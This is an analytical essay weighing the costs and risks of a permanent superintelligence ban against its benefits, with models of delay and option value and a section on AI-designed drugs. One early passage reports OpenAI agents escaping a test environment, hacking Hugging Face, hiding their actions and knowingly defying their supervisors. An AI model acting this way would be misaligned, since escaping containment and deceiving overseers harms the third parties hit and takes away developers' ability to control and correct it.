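# Forgone Benefits and Risk-Risk Tradeoffs of a Permanent Ban on Superintelligence

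## The proposed bans and the objection that they have a price

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks, such as research, planning, programming and persuasion. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that it is one level above "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI that equals human reasoning. It also differs from narrow AI tools, which do only one kind of job, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, though they may do it far better than any person. There is no agreed threshold for superintelligence. It could mean beating the average adult or the best specialist, at most tasks or at every task, and the people who want to prohibit superintelligence have set the threshold in different places. A ban with a lower threshold forgoes more benefits, because it rules out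 more systems that people would have found useful.

Supporters of a prohibition think that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, and that losing control of it could be irreversible. Developers train modern AI models rather than writing them line by line, and training gives them no reliable way to determine what a model will aim at. They can correct a weak model that has picked up the wrong aims, but perhaps not one that plans better than they do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, holds one of the bleakest views. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed international agreement starts from the claim that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Others give lower odds but still find them unacceptable. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has spoken of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity,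 a figure mentioned in a discussion between Senator Bernie Sanders and two Chinese experts that was transcribed by Pekingnology, a newsletter about China. But a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that MIRI's thesis depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

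Events in the summer of 2026 brought the worry into Congress. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) escaped their test environment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). The breach is good evidence that developers can lose control of existing systems, but much weaker evidence about extinction, since people found the breach and stopped it.

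### Three proposals and how long each would last

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the best-known call for a ban in October 2025. The one-sentence statement asks for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Signatories include Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full wording and FLI's definition of superintelligence, which is AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This is a fairly high bar, because a system has to beat the best people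 and not just typical ones.

FLI is therefore asking for a ban that lasts until its conditions are met. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures and denied that it is a ban "in the usual sense". No one knows how long the ban would last, because the statement specifies no date, no test of safety and no body with the authority to declare that scientists agree.

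Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want a stricter ban. The online resources that MIRI assembled for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, include a complete draft treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. States would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means", and not to permit activities that "materially advance" toward it. The treaty defines superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive abilities exceed ours by enough that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a finished system against that definition, so the treaty's day-to-day rules concern hardware and training. Inspectors would supervise any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns. The treaty would also presume that anyone who trains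 AI beyond its limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

The treaty would have unlimited duration, and no scientific finding would end it automatically. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a more detailed version as an agreement between the United States and China. The parties would hold a review conference every three years and could amend the text by consensus. A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during those months the others could take steps to ensure that it kept no capacity to pursue superintelligence. The ban may still be intended as temporary. MIRI presents the agreement as a way to buy time, in part for research on how to design superhuman minds safely, and does not say that humanity should never build superintelligence. The preamble of the earlier draft also refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions".

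Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is permanent by its sponsors' own description. Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. The bill would ban anyone from building or deploying artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports them from the bill text:

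- a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks;
- a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Either is enough. The sponsors' earlier definition was broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released on September 3, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A ban on systems that match humans would also have covered AGI. The newer wording is narrower, but it still doesn't specify which humans a system has to outperform.

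The bill's reach is also uncertain because accounts differ on how it treats possible precursors to superintelligence. Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call reports include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because models well short of superintelligence can deceive people, and if that alone made a system illegal, the permanent ban would cover much ordinary AI development.

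Separately from the ban, the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The threshold is far below superintelligence. According to an estimate that MIRI cites, about 30 models had passed it by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. The pause would therefore also hold back improvements to ordinary commercial systems while it lasted. MIRI's own agreement would forbid any training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold.

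A person who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". They compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls against superintelligence.

The bill, which had no number on the day it was introduced, is unlikely to pass. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump opposes such limits. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that worries about the same risks, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends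 in January 2027. Several employees of leading AI companies support it. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is a weaker claim than saying it should be permanent. A later Congress could repeal even a permanent statute.

A 2026 bill from British lawmakers would also ban superintelligent AI. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) links both bills to growing fear that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control.

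### What the critics say a ban would cost

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank for science and technology policy, replied to Sanders and Casar in September 2026 with a short statement by its president, Daniel Castro. He called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" and argued that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He said the benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks "remain speculative", so a ban would give up much of AI's promise based on predictions. He also argued that China would continue regardless, so the United States would lose its lead and the underlying risks would remain. Castro would prefer to pursue safety research, testing and security work alongside the development of more capable AI.

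Part of Castro's objection applies to the pause rather than the permanent ban. He writes about banning advances in AI in general, but the permanent prohibition applies to superintelligence, and Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. Most supporters of a ban say something similar. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who signed the FLI statement, wants rapid development of AI tools that help cure diseases, and MIRI's agreement permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery. A ban that permits narrow AI tools would give up fairly little if those tools can deliver most of what people hope for from superintelligence, but it may give up a great deal if they can't. Whether they can is an empirical question, and Castro's statement contains no evidence on it.

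His contrast between tangible benefits and speculative risks also has a problem, because the tangible benefits come from AI that already exists, which a ban on superintelligence need not affect. The benefits that a permanent ban would forgo are those of a machine nobody has released, and they are predictions, just as the dangers are. An analyst can reasonably discount both as uncertain, but discounting only one prejudges the answer.

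Still, Castro is right that a ban has costs and that its supporters owe an account of them.

### Trading one risk for another

The same problem arises in medicine and environmental regulation. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener examined cases from both fields in which an effort to reduce one danger increased another. In their terms, the target risk is the danger a measure aims to reduce, and the countervailing risk is the new or increased danger the measure causes. A risk-risk tradeoff is a choice that requires weighing one against the other.

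A small daily dose of aspirin, for example, makes blood less likely to clot, which lowers the chance of a heart attack (the target risk) but raises the chance of a serious stomach bleed (the countervailing risk). The benefit usually outweighs the harm for a patient who has already had a heart attack, but often doesn't for a healthy older person. Adding a second drug that protects the stomach may improve both sides of the tradeoff. Graham and Wiener call an option of this kind "risk-superior" and urge analysts to look for one before they accept a trade. Castro claims that safety work alongside AI development is such an option, while his opponents claim the same for narrow AI tools without superintelligence.

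Graham and Wiener also ask whether the countervailing risk is the same kind of harm as the target risk, and whether it falls on the same people. If the United States stops and a less careful developer elsewhere builds superintelligence instead, everyone faces the original danger again. This partly cancels the ban's benefit, and Graham and Wiener call it a risk offset. If states went to war over enforcement, that would be a risk substitution, a different danger for the same people. MIRI's agreement would allow narrow military operations against facilities that are developing superintelligence, as a last resort, although MIRI argues that an orderly process makes such conflict less likely. In other cases the harm moves to someone else, as when a ban protects later generations but leaves people who are ill today worse off.

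In these terms, the case against a permanent ban consists of four claims. They rest on different evidence, and any of them could be false even if the others are true.

1. A ban gives up gains. Cures, discoveries and economic growth that superintelligence would have produced never arrive, or arrive later by slower means. These are forgone benefits. They are not countervailing risks, because nobody ends up worse off than today.
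2. A ban leaves other dangers in place. Pandemics and nuclear war go on threatening people, and a superintelligence that might have reduced the threat is not there to do it. Castro's remark about underlying risks is narrower than this, since he seems to have in mind the dangers of AI itself, which remain if China keeps building.
3. A ban creates dangers of its own. Castro's example is a decisive Chinese lead in AI. These are countervailing risks in the strict sense.
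4. Delay is costly in itself. Even someone who wants superintelligence eventually, and wants it safe, has to reckon with everyone who dies during the wait. Castro does not make this argument, but it may be the most troublesome of the four for supporters of a ban, because it applies to FLI's conditional ban and to a short pause as well.

The claims overlap, so a careful tally has to avoid counting the same death twice. For example, if a patient dies of cancer in 2045 and superintelligence would have found a cure by then, that death is both a forgone medical benefit and a harm caused by delay.

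The standard measure of the target risk is the catastrophe probability, often written P(doom), which is the chance that superintelligence, if launched, kills everyone or nearly everyone. People often quote figures that do not assume a launch, and these are easy to confuse with the catastrophe probability. Hinton's 10 to 20%, for example, is a chance that AI wipes out humanity, which presumably allows for the possibility that nobody ever builds superintelligence. If, for illustration, we use the middle of his range, 15%, and assume that a launch is only 50% likely and that no lesser AI could wipe out humanity, the catastrophe probability is 0.15 / 0.5, or 30%.

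The opposing quantity is the background hazard, which is the yearly chance of death, or of human extinction, from causes other than superintelligence. For an individual, it comes mostly from disease and old age. For the species, it comes from threats such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts, and is far smaller. An analyst has to state which one they are using, because an argument that works with the hazard to individuals may fail with the hazard to humanity.

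Humanity would face the risk of catastrophe once, at launch, while the background hazard accumulates every year. If a person's hazard is *m* per year, the chance of dying within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*T*. At a hypothetical rate of 1% a year, this is about 18% over 20 years and 63% over a century. For that person, a launch with an 18% catastrophe probability is about as likely to be fatal as 20 years of waiting. The two are not equally bad, however, because a catastrophe at launch could kill everyone at once, while the background hazard would kill only some people, over two decades. The comparison also favors superintelligence by assuming that a successful launch would eliminate the background hazard. But under a permanent ban *T* has no upper limit, and the hazard keeps accumulating unless something other than superintelligence reduces it.

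## Deciding what the ban is compared with

The loss from a ban is the difference between the world with it and the world without it, so an analyst has to describe both worlds to estimate it. The estimate depends mostly on how long the ban lasts, which AI systems stay legal, and what would happen without the ban. People who disagree about whether a ban is worthwhile have often made different assumptions about these things without stating them.

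### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer could launch a superintelligence today, that it would certainly be safe, and that it would produce a constant $1 trillion a year in benefits that nothing else could produce. A ten-year pause would then cost $10 trillion, and a conditional ban that ended after 30 years would cost $30 trillion. The cost of a permanent ban would grow without limit. To get a finite total, the analyst has to stop counting at some date or apply a discount rate, which gives later benefits less weight.

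| Length of ban | Loss over 100 years | Loss with a 3% discount rate and no end date | Change over 100 years if launching is risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $10 trillion | $8.5 trillion | gain of $5.5 trillion |
| 30 years | $30 trillion | $19.6 trillion | loss of $13.5 trillion |
| Permanent | $100 trillion | $33.3 trillion | loss of $80 trillion |

Over a century, a permanent ban costs ten times as much as the pause, but only about four times as much once the discount rate is applied. The last column includes the risk that the launch causes a catastrophe, which is 20% for a launch today and falls to 5% with safety research during the ban. Launching now produces an expected $80 trillion over the century (80% of $100 trillion). Launching after ten years produces $85.5 trillion (95% of $90 trillion), so the pause has the higher expected value even without counting the people a catastrophe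 would kill. The 30-year ban does worse because, in this example, its last 20 years don't reduce the risk any further.

The losses also shrink if AI systems that remain legal under the ban can provide some of the same benefits. If narrow AI tools could supply 60% of the yearly benefit, the first column would fall to $4 trillion, $12 trillion and $40 trillion.

### What stays legal, and what happens without a ban

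In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that people could keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars under a ban, and they favor exceptions for medical AI that has proper oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". They accept that people would miss out on systems somewhat smarter than today's. They also point out that if inspectors cannot tell whether a cluster of chips is running a medical model or training a more general one, they may have to stop both, so better inspection methods would reduce the benefits lost to a ban.

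Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is less optimistic about the exceptions. Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who writes here for himself, likes the idea of steering development toward narrower and less autonomous systems, but he guesses that doing so would sacrifice more than its proponents hope.

The comparison also depends on what developers and governments would do without a ban. They might race with few rules, work under a licensing system, or hold back until they could launch more safely. Carlsmith illustrates how much this matters with a hypothetical example of two rival countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Compared with a race that your country would win, a ban that both countries keep lowers the risk by 40 percentage points,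 while a ban that only your country keeps raises it by 10.

A ban is harder to justify when compared with licensing, because a licensing body would already stop some dangerous systems. The Sanders–Casar bill includes a licensing system, so the natural comparison for its permanent clause is the same bill without that clause. The new department would then decide whether anyone could build superintelligence. The permanent clause gives up the benefits of any really safe system the department would one day approve, but gives up nothing extra if the department would always refuse. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a similar compromise in which a pause lasts only until a regulator is ready to monitor the most advanced models. The essay also warns that regulation usually stops good things along with bad ones, so licensing has forgone benefits too.

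Adding the option of a later, safer launch changes the comparison most. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) first compares launching at once with never launching. He considers only the life expectancy of people alive today, and assumes that a successful launch would raise it from 40 more years to about 1,400. On these assumptions, launching is better unless the probability of catastrophe exceeds 97%. He then allows for a later launch. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, his formula gives an ideal wait of a little over nine years. Under these assumptions, launching after that wait is better than either an immediate launch or a permanent ban.

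### The "now or never" dispute

Supporters of a ban often object that critics offer them only two options, superintelligence now or never. Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, calls this a false dichotomy. He and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. For them, the choice is between rushing ahead, which they expect to kill everyone, and taking the time to do the job properly. Bostrom notes that their plan seems to involve a very long delay, during which a team of people genetically engineered for extreme intelligence would help to make the transition safe. If that means engineering embryos, the delay would be at least a couple of decades, since the team would have to be born and grow up.

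Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has said that never building AGI would be the worst catastrophe in history and would lose nearly all of the future's value (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, 2023). But he thinks humanity is much more likely to be too reckless than too cautious.

It would therefore be unfair to hold the treaty's drafters responsible for all the downsides of a permanent ban simply because their draft has no end date. A critic has to show that the ban would last longer than they intend. Bostrom tries to do this. He worries that a moratorium presented as brief could become a "permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without ever making it permanent, and he describes two ways this could happen.

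The launch of a superintelligence could be postponed repeatedly because people often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future, a habit that economists call hyperbolic discounting. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but balks at the edge. Suppose a person rates the danger of a launch at 10 and its benefit, which comes a year later, at 15, and gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. A year before the launch, the danger counts as 5 and the benefit as 7.5, so the person is in favor. On the day itself, the danger counts as 10 and the benefit still as 7.5, so the person asks for another year, and does the same when that year is up.

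The other mechanism is turnover among the people who control the decision, and it does not depend on such inconsistency. Old and sick people have the most to gain from an early launch, because they may not live to see a late one. But the people in control may always be fairly young and healthy, and may sensibly prefer to wait a few decades. By then a new group has taken over and has the same reasons to wait, so the launch never comes even though nobody has changed their mind.

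In Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the recommended wait gets shorter each year if safety research makes the progress that the model assumes. In the example with a nine-year wait, the catastrophe probability would fall from 50% to 45% after a year, and the new wait would be about eight years. A reader commenting on the online version objected that if the model gives a three-year wait today, it will give three years again next year, and so on forever. That would happen only if people expected progress every year and it kept failing to arrive, which could well happen under a ban that also stopped the experiments safety researchers need.

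Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, since somebody would eventually go ahead. He worries more about endless postponement under a single dominant power, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. An effective worldwide ban would probably need one or the other, so his worry becomes more plausible as a ban becomes more effective. The worry is weakest for a ban in one country, because developers elsewhere could carry on.

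In a 2023 interview, Bostrom called permanence unlikely but said the chance was growing. Mowshowitz put the probability that humanity never builds AGI at more than 1%, and at less than 10% if AGI is not too hard to build and civilization survives the next few decades. These are guesses, and the comparison needs the chance of permanence *given* that governments adopt a ban, which must be higher because permanence is very unlikely without one. Mowshowitz also complains that critics switch between saying that nobody can stop AI and saying that people could easily stop it forever. An analyst can give some probability to each outcome, but both cannot happen under the same ban.

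### The value of keeping the choice open

The usual argument for waiting is that a legislature can repeal a law, but nobody can undo extinction. Waiting therefore has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A two-period decision tree illustrates this. In the first period, a government either allows a launch or makes everyone wait. If everyone waits, researchers learn in the second period whether the system is safe, and the government then decides whether to allow the launch.

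Suppose the system has a 70% chance of being safe. A safe launch is worth 100 points now or 90 later, a catastrophe is worth −200, and life without superintelligence is worth 0.

| Choice | If the system is safe (70%) | If it is unsafe (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | −200 | 10 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 90 | 0 | 63 |

Launching now is better than never launching, but waiting is much better than both, entirely because of what the government could learn from research. If research revealed nothing, launching later would have the same odds and be worth 3 points (0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 200), which is less than launching now.

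Critics would add a branch in which the ban becomes permanent and nobody can launch even a system that everyone knows to be safe. In this example, waiting is still the best choice unless the chance of that is above 84%. But if the chance that the system is unsafe is only 5%, launching now is worth 85 points and waiting is worth 85.5, so a 0.6% chance that the ban becomes permanent is enough to make launching better. A chance of permanence in Mowshowitz's range of 1 to 10% would therefore favor launching for someone who thinks catastrophe is 5% likely, but not for someone who thinks it is 30% likely.

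The tree also rests on the assumption that going without superintelligence is far better than extinction. Bensinger's remark about losing nearly all of the future's value suggests a different scale, on which a permanent ban is nearly as bad as a catastrophe. Suppose both score 0, success scores 100, and waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe from 30% to 5%. Ignoring losses from delay, launching now has an expected score of 70, and waiting has one of 95 if the ban is later lifted. The ban is then better than launching now only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 26%. If launching now had a 95% chance of catastrophe instead, that limit would rise to about 95%. On Bensinger's values, then, the case for a ban depends much less on laws being easier to reverse than extinction, and much more on how dangerous a launch would be today.

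Option value is also a reason to have the ability to stop AI development without using it yet. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", and thinks governments should prepare to restrain developers in case stronger evidence of danger appears. Similarly, when Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and wait longer if they go badly. A permanent ban, taken literally, would rule out a launch even if the evidence of safety were good.

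### When would a ban be hard to reverse?

Legally, Congress could reverse the Sanders–Casar bill fairly easily. MIRI's proposed agreement would be harder to relax, because its consensus rule gives every party a veto, and a country that withdrew would not necessarily be free to build superintelligence.

FLI's conditional ban could be harder to end than it looks, because nobody is assigned to decide when its conditions are met. Carlsmith warns against very high standards such as formal proof of safety or near-total consensus, since other dangers continue during the wait. He would prefer a working procedure for approving the next step in development as well as forbidding it.

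Some bans have ended quickly. In July 1974, a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from viruses that cause tumors. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year, and by 1978 researchers had produced human insulin in engineered bacteria. The moratorium delayed the field's benefits by months or perhaps a couple of years.

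The moratorium ended quickly in part because the scientists observing it wanted to get back to work and had a large say in when they could. They had also planned a meeting to settle the matter, and they could resume the safer experiments first. A ban on superintelligence would probably have few of these features. Legislators or treaty members would decide when to end it, FLI would also require public support for lifting it, and no small experiment could show conclusively that a far more capable system was safe. A somewhat closer case is the US government's October 2014 pause on funding for research that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It lasted until December 2017, when the government introduced a new review process.

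Other restrictions have lasted. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months. The government then decided to abandon nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 2023. But Germany had already planned a phase-out, so the moratorium largely revived an earlier policy. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. That moratorium ended in 1961, but a 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground and is still in force. Many countries have also kept bans on human cloning for decades.

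These cases are too few and too selectively chosen to give a probability, but they suggest that restrictions last when people can manage without the thing being restricted. Nuclear powers could test underground, Germany had other sources of electricity, and few people want to clone themselves. If superintelligence would be as valuable as the critics believe, there would be far more pressure to lift a ban on it.

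Still, governments may keep a bad rule even when removing it would bring large benefits. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves believe that the US Food and Drug Administration kills more people by delaying drugs than it saves by keeping dangerous ones off the market, and that regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear power industry. If they are right, officials can keep harmful restrictions in place for decades, which is what Bostrom fears.

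Technical progress might end a ban even if governments don't repeal it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance about every eight months. If that continued, a secret project with a tenth of the leading developer's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. A ban would probably slow this progress, but Carlsmith doubts that governments could sustain one for decades. A ban that is hard to sustain is less likely to become permanent by accident, but it might end when someone who evaded it launches a superintelligence.

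The critics' fear is most realistic for a worldwide ban with strong enforcement, no achievable standard for lifting it, and public hostility to superintelligence. Bostrom expects a moratorium to last longer if it grows out of a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. Demands for a ban can also become stricter over time. In March 2026, a draft bill from Senator Bernie Sanders's office (2026) for a moratorium on new AI data centers quoted FLI's call for a prohibition that could be lifted with scientific consensus and public support. Six months later, Sanders proposed a permanent prohibition.

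One remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a restriction on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses as a protection against entrenched power. They would also make the postponement Bostrom describes harder, since the ban would expire if lawmakers did nothing. But it would then expire even if no one had made superintelligence safe.

### Errors in published comparisons

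The estimated cost of a temporary ban should include the cost of a permanent one only in proportion to the chance that the ban becomes permanent. In the worked example with a safe launch, a 10% chance that the ten-year pause becomes permanent raises its expected cost over a century from $10 trillion to $19 trillion, still far below the $100 trillion cost of a permanent ban. A common mistake is to count the full cost of a permanent ban against a temporary one. Bostrom's 97% threshold, for example, is not an argument against a ten-year pause, because he calculated it for a choice between launching now and never launching.

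Another mistake is to compare a ban with a risk-free launch. The medical and economic gains Castro has in mind would come from superintelligence only if the launch succeeded, so they should count for less the more likely a catastrophe is.

Some supporters of a ban make the opposite mistake. Yudkowsky says that delay would lead to deaths if superintelligence did not kill "exactly the same people", which treats catastrophe as certain. If the probability of catastrophe is 20%, there is an 80% chance that the launch would go well and that some of those people would live longer because of it. Carlsmith has also noticed that some advocates would support restraint even at a risk of 1% or less, without asking how quickly waiting would reduce it. At 1%, even a pause that removed the danger completely would lower the probability of catastrophe by only one percentage point.

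## Estimating the medical and scientific gains forgone

About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 170,000 a day. Around three quarters die of conditions such as heart disease, cancer, lung disease and dementia, most of which become more common with age. Critics of a ban argue that superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by finding cures, and perhaps by slowing aging itself, so each day of delay means more deaths. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), which disputes this argument, describes its implication: if the promise is true, anyone who slows the technology down, even because of serious risks, is letting people die.

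Some supporters of a ban accept much of this argument. Yudkowsky agrees that smarter-than-human AI could find cures for the diseases of aging far faster than people could. He and critics of a ban disagree about how much of the gain would arrive without such AI, and about how likely launching it is to go well.

### From discovery to treatment

A new treatment saves lives only after researchers discover it, trials show that it works, factories make it and patients receive it. More intelligence would help much more with some of these steps than with others.

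Superintelligence would probably help most with drug discovery. Researchers usually look for a protein that drives a disease and then for a molecule that acts on it, and both searches are enormous. They have no good way to target about 85% of proteins with drugs, according to research listed in Demsas's debate notes, *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (2026). They have spent decades trying to target c-Myc and p53, two of the proteins that matter most in cancer. The cost of developing a new medicine has also been doubling roughly every nine years, according to *Must AI cure cancer?*, so an analyst can't assume that ordinary research would soon catch up.

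Trials are harder to speed up. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives typical figures for the three phases that a drug has to pass before a company can apply for approval:

| Phase | People | Question | Duration | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
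| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the rates in the last column gives the share of drugs entering trials that get through all three phases, which is only six or seven in every hundred. Intelligence can do little to shorten a trial that has to follow a slow disease for a year, but it could help researchers choose better drugs to test. If every drug that entered trials worked, the same number of trials would produce about 15 times as many treatments.

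Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks these obstacles are serious. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic, she points out that cancer data are finite, that the experiments and trials that produce them cannot run at the speed of a computer, and that experimenting freely on patients would be unethical.

The obstacles reduce the gain less than they seem to, however, because a fixed delay at the end postpones a cure equally whether humans or a superintelligence find it. Suppose human researchers would find a cure in 2100, a superintelligence would find it in 2040, and trials and production would take ten years in either case. Patients would still get the cure 60 years earlier, in 2050 instead of 2110. The obstacles matter much more when research needs many rounds of experiments, each building on the last,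 as cancer research often does, because a superintelligence would have to wait for the results of every round.

Design can take up very little of the time needed to develop a vaccine, as the first Covid-19 vaccines show. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and US regulators authorized it in December. Nearly all the time between went into testing and production. Vaccines normally take years to test, but money and political urgency shortened the process.

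Delivery depends even more on politics and money. Modern drugs cure about 95% of people with hepatitis C who take them, yet about two thirds of patients do not get proper treatment, according to figures Demsas cites. About a quarter of American adults were behind on recommended cancer screenings in 2021. A superintelligence might make treatments cheaper to produce and easier to take, but governments and insurers would still decide who pays for them. An estimate of lives saved should therefore count only the people who would receive a treatment.

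### Amodei's forecast

The best-known forecast of what superhuman AI could do for medicine is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He imagined AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners, uses computers freely and runs as millions of copies. According to The Atlantic, he predicted that it could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and potentially reduce cancer deaths by 95%.

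Amodei expected experiments and trials to hold AI back, so he predicted a decade of rapid progress rather than a year. That decade begins only when AI of this kind exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026, so it is too early to say whether the medical part of his forecast was right. But there is now some evidence on whether AI can find drugs that work and how much time it saves.

### Drugs that AI helped to design

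Rentosertib, a pill from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, has gone through the most informative trial so far. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. Getting from the target to a molecule ready for preclinical development took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Insilico's own *AI Meets IPF* gives an industry average of two and a half to four years for this stage, so AI may have saved one to two and a half years. Developing a drug can take up to 15 years in all.

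Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report the first trial of rentosertib in patients. They randomly assigned 71 people to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks in a double-blind trial that mainly tested safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo, and some stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhea.

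The trial attracted attention for its lung function result. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval for the change, 10.9 to 185.9 ml) and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on the placebo (−116.1 to 75.6 ml). This is encouraging, but the groups were small. A rough calculation from these figures gives an interval for the difference between the groups of about 10 ml in the placebo's favor to nearly 250 ml in the drug's. The trial therefore can't rule out that the drug has no effect on lung function, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

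A larger trial, which began in September 2026, will compare rentosertib with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 centers in China. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that a lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well. Testing will therefore take much longer than the time AI saved in discovery. Insilico Medicine (2026) called this the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug developed with generative AI, but whether it was the first depends on what counts as "developed with." Generate Biomedicines says it used AI to optimize GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, and the first patient in that drug's phase 3 trials received a dose in January.

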